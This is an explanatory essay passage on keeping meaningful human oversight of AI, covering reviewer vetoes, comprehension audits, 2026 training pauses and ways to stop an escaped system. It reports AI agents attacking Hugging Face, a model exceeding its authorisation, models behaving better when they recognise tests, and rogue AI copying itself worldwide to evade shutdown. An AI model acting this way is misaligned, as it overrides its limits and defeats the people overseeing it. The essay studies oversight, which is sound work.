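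Making each AI system obey its owner would not solve the problem, because the owners would still be competing. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) also argues that well-behaved individual systems can add up to a harmful society. He cites research in which organisations of several AI agents achieved their goals more effectively while becoming less aligned.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Their account includes feedback that makes the slide worse, but none that slows it. But people form movements, change laws and refuse to use things they dislike, so the path may branch or reverse. Jedlička doesn't think the result would necessarily be peaceful, since fear of advanced AI could cause social upheaval before the technology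 arrives.

The objection is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion. This explains why opposition might fail but doesn't show that it would. The outcome probably depends on when people object. Dockers can close a port by striking while it needs their labour, but not once machines load the ships.

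### A veto that works

The water company's managers have a formal veto, which is the right to stop a system. An effective veto is the ability to use that right when it matters. It requires information, competence, time, authority and a fallback that people can tolerate.

Suppose a city council lets an AI system decide housing benefit claims, and one reviewer can reverse any decision. The table shows how she could lack each thing she needs, and how the council could find out.

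| What she needs | How she could lack it | How the council could check |
|---|---|---|
| Information | She sees the system's summary but not the claimant's documents | Give her some cases with a misleading summary |
| Competence | She has never decided a claim without the system | Ask her to decide some claims unaided |
| Time | Decisions arrive faster than she can read them | Measure how long a proper review takes |
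| Authority | Her manager overrules anyone who delays payments | Count how many of her reversals stand |
| An affordable fallback | Nobody else can process claims by hand | Switch the system off for a day |

Time is the easiest to calculate. If the reviewer works for 8 hours and the system makes 2,000 decisions, she has 14.4 seconds for each. She can read a name and an amount in that time, but not a tenancy agreement.

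If a proper review takes five minutes, she can do 96 a day, or about 5 percent of the decisions. Reviewing all 2,000 would take 21 people, which would probably cancel the savings that led the council to buy the system. If 20 of the 2,000 decisions are wrong and she reviews 96 at random, she will find about one error a day on average, and none on more than a third of days. Over a few weeks she can still notice that the system makes mistakes, and the council can then suspend it. But she can't protect most individual claimants, although the council may tell them that a person oversees every decision.

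The fallback affects how sure people must be before they act. Suppose the water company's managers suspect that their system is about to cause damage. Let p be the chance that they are right, H the harm they would prevent by stopping it, and C the cost of stopping. It makes sense to stop if

p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose H is £20 million. In the first year the staff can still run the pumps by hand, so stopping costs £1 million in overtime, and the managers should stop if they think the chance of damage is more than 5 percent. Ten years later, stopping would leave a city short of water and cost £15 million, so they should stop only if they think the chance is more than 75 percent. Even if the system is no more dangerous and the managers are just as careful, they now need much stronger evidence before stopping, and it may come too late.

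### When people stop checking

A reviewer who has enough time may still not use it. People who work with a machine that is usually right tend to accept its answers and overlook problems it doesn't flag, which psychologists call automation bias. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* cites 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. The council might therefore get better reviews by holding the reviewer accountable for particular decisions, but blaming her for errors she had 14.4 seconds to catch would be unfair and wouldn't help.

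Relying on AI can also stop people from gaining the skills they need to check it. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and finding faults, and on average they didn't save a significant amount of time. The experiments don't show that experts lose skills they already have, because they concern people learning something new, but every profession needs new experts.

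AI companies face the same difficulty with their own software. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75 percent of their new code. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Another OpenAI researcher said that people were still reading the code about one model generation ago, but that staff now have to ask one copy of GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, to read what another copy has produced.

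The companies don't publish figures on how well their staff understand this code, so *Comprehension Audits* uses data from public AI projects instead. The data cover 224 organisations and 54,000 to 162,000 accepted software changes per quarter. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46 percent of the earlier rate for changes with no detected use of AI, and to 36 percent for changes made with AI.

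If output is 2.83 times what it was and comments per line are 46 percent of what they were, the total number of comments has risen by about 30 percent. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover somewhat different groups of people, but it suggests that reviewers paid about as much attention as before and spread it over far more code. Another person still reviewed about 80 percent of ordinary changes without detected AI use, but for accounts that submit very large numbers of changes automatically, the share reviewed fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent. Comments are also an imperfect measure of understanding, since a reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say.

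### Examining the people who approve the work

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes testing directly whether teams understand their own work, in something like an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of research or software, such as a change to how a company trains its models, and study it without telling the team. They then call the team to a meeting at short notice, so nobody has time to cram. In perhaps 90 minutes, its members have to explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions.

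Somebody on the team has to understand each important part of the work, though no one person has to know everything. The auditors don't expect anyone to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry can. If the team fails the audit, the company has to pause every release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. A department that keeps failing loses its authority to release anything. Individuals aren't punished, so they have less reason to bluff.

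Auditors can detect a widespread problem by checking a random sample of projects. If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure. If only one in 20 would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. The company can't tell from a single failure which other projects are in trouble, but it gives the auditors a reason to look more closely.

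No leading AI company has tried this, so nobody knows how much it would cost or whether the grades would be consistent. Even an honest, competent team that explains its work well could miss a flaw that an AI system had hidden. The audits address competence and information, and a failed audit gives someone the authority to stop a release. They help less with time and don't provide a fallback. To have a fallback, a company would also have to practise working with its AI systems switched off.

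### The pauses of 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their work in 2026. OpenAI explained in *Path to Astra* (2026) that after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it paused one kind of training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

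OpenAI went further in September after another incident. According to the Associated Press, it paused training of its latest models and said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) adds that the company dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

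These decisions delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money, in an industry where competitors are close behind. They are evidence against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. But the companies stopped training, tests and a planned release. The models weren't on sale yet, so no hospital or bank depended on them. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use every day would be much harder. OpenAI also acted only after its agents had done things it hadn't intended, so the pauses are better evidence that it can stop its own work than that it can recognise a problem early.

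But in February Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. This is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, acting on a company that has often presented itself as the most cautious of the large developers. Its pauses in August show that it may still stop without a pledge, but outsiders can hold a company to a promise more easily than to its judgment at the time.

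Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises it, corrects its course and approves the result. Claude at least collaborates with people on more than 90 percent of the work. These ratings may be inaccurate because Anthropic used its own models to make them. The definition of "leads" doesn't require the person who approves the result to understand it.

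If these shares keep growing, pausing may become more disruptive, because a company that stops using its model for research may also slow its work on safeguards, which it may need before it can safely start again. It could avoid this by keeping an older model it trusts, or enough people who can do the safety work themselves.

### Whether trust and competition will protect people

Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to keep control because AI systems must prove reliable in less important jobs first, and because poorly controlled AI is bad for business. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

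Both arguments work well against systems that are obviously unreliable. But a good record in a small job is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a system handles 1,000 small claims without a serious error, we can be 95 percent confident that its rate of serious errors on such claims is below about 0.3 percent. In a larger job with 10,000 decisions a day, that rate would mean 30 serious errors a day. The council would therefore need a much longer trial before relying on the system for the larger job.

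A longer trial doesn't help if the system behaves differently once the job matters. Großmann cites a 2026 experiment in which researchers further trained models on texts describing safety tests. The models then refused more harmful requests on such tests, which suggests that knowing about a test can make a model look safer than it is. A system that misbehaved only on larger jobs, like the bookkeeping model that waited until it could move enough money, would pass every trial.

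Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. They point out that developers can examine the inside of a model, use AI to detect deception, and keep other defences in place in case some deception goes undetected. This is a reasonable research programme, but the argument from earned trust depends on it succeeding.

The business argument for oversight depends on who pays for failure. Suppose a company spends £1 million a year on overseeing an AI system, and without that oversight the yearly chance of a £50 million accident would be 4 percentage points higher. Oversight then prevents an average of £2 million of harm a year. A company that bears the whole loss will keep paying for oversight. If three quarters of the loss falls on other people, oversight saves the company an average of only £500,000 a year, so the company saves money by cutting it.

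Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that companies have often competed by neglecting safety, as American mine owners and meatpackers did, because they could pass the costs on to others. Regulation ended such races by making companies bear those costs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same approach to work for AI in each industry. It will probably work where harm is easy to trace, but less well where harm is diffuse, as with social media.

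Losing the ability to stop is even harder for a regulator or a court to put a value on. When the council dismisses its last experienced claims officer, no claimant is harmed that day, and the system may go on making better decisions than she did. The same is true of each council that does this after it. If something eventually goes wrong in many places at once, no single council will have caused the shortage of people who could take over.

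Good performance can make it harder to keep the ability to stop an AI system. Overseers stay in practice when they have to correct an unreliable system every day, but once a system has earned trust by working well, its owner has a good reason to dismiss them. A regulator could require important services to keep a working fallback and test it regularly, much as airlines must keep training pilots for emergencies that most will never experience.

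### Stopping a system that has escaped

A company can cut the power to its own computers, but if a system has copied itself to machines around the world, the company can't shut them all off. According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), AI companies are building emergency brakes, but researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

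In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers the extreme case in which an AI system has spread worldwide and threatens catastrophe. He examines three methods that the United States might in theory use on its own, quickly and with global effect.

One way to try to stop an AI system would be to set off nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Nobody knows how well this would work, because buildings shield much of the equipment inside them. It could also wreck the power and communications that people would need to fight the system, and other nuclear powers might take it for an attack and retaliate.

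The United States could instead try to shut down the internet. This would interrupt banking, public safety and many other services, and seriously harm people. It probably wouldn't work completely, because engineers built the internet to keep running when parts of it fail, and many of its operators are in other countries. Even a successful shutdown would only stop the system from spreading and coordinating. People would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet.

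The remaining method is to release specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue system for computing power or hunt it down. This might do less damage, but such tools are speculative. They might fail against a sophisticated opponent, or escape control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of these methods is likely to be reliable, and that governments should focus on preventing the situation and jointly planning for it. His conclusion doesn't apply to every escape, because he left out local measures such as cutting the power to a particular data centre, which would probably be better if people knew where the system was running. An escaped system that had reached only a few data centres would therefore be much easier to stop than one that had spread worldwide.

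Governments responding to an attack also need to know who or what is responsible. This was a key need in four exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), in which participants played senior American officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. OpenAI took nine days to recognise an attack by its own agents, and officials dealing with an unknown system might have less information.

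Preparation can make stopping an AI system less disruptive, though it can't make the extreme methods safe. If hospitals can work from paper records for a week and water companies can run their pumps by hand, a government can disconnect networks on weaker evidence, while the AI system is still in only a few places. Governments could also agree in advance how to warn one another, so that one country's emergency shutdown doesn't look like the start of a war.
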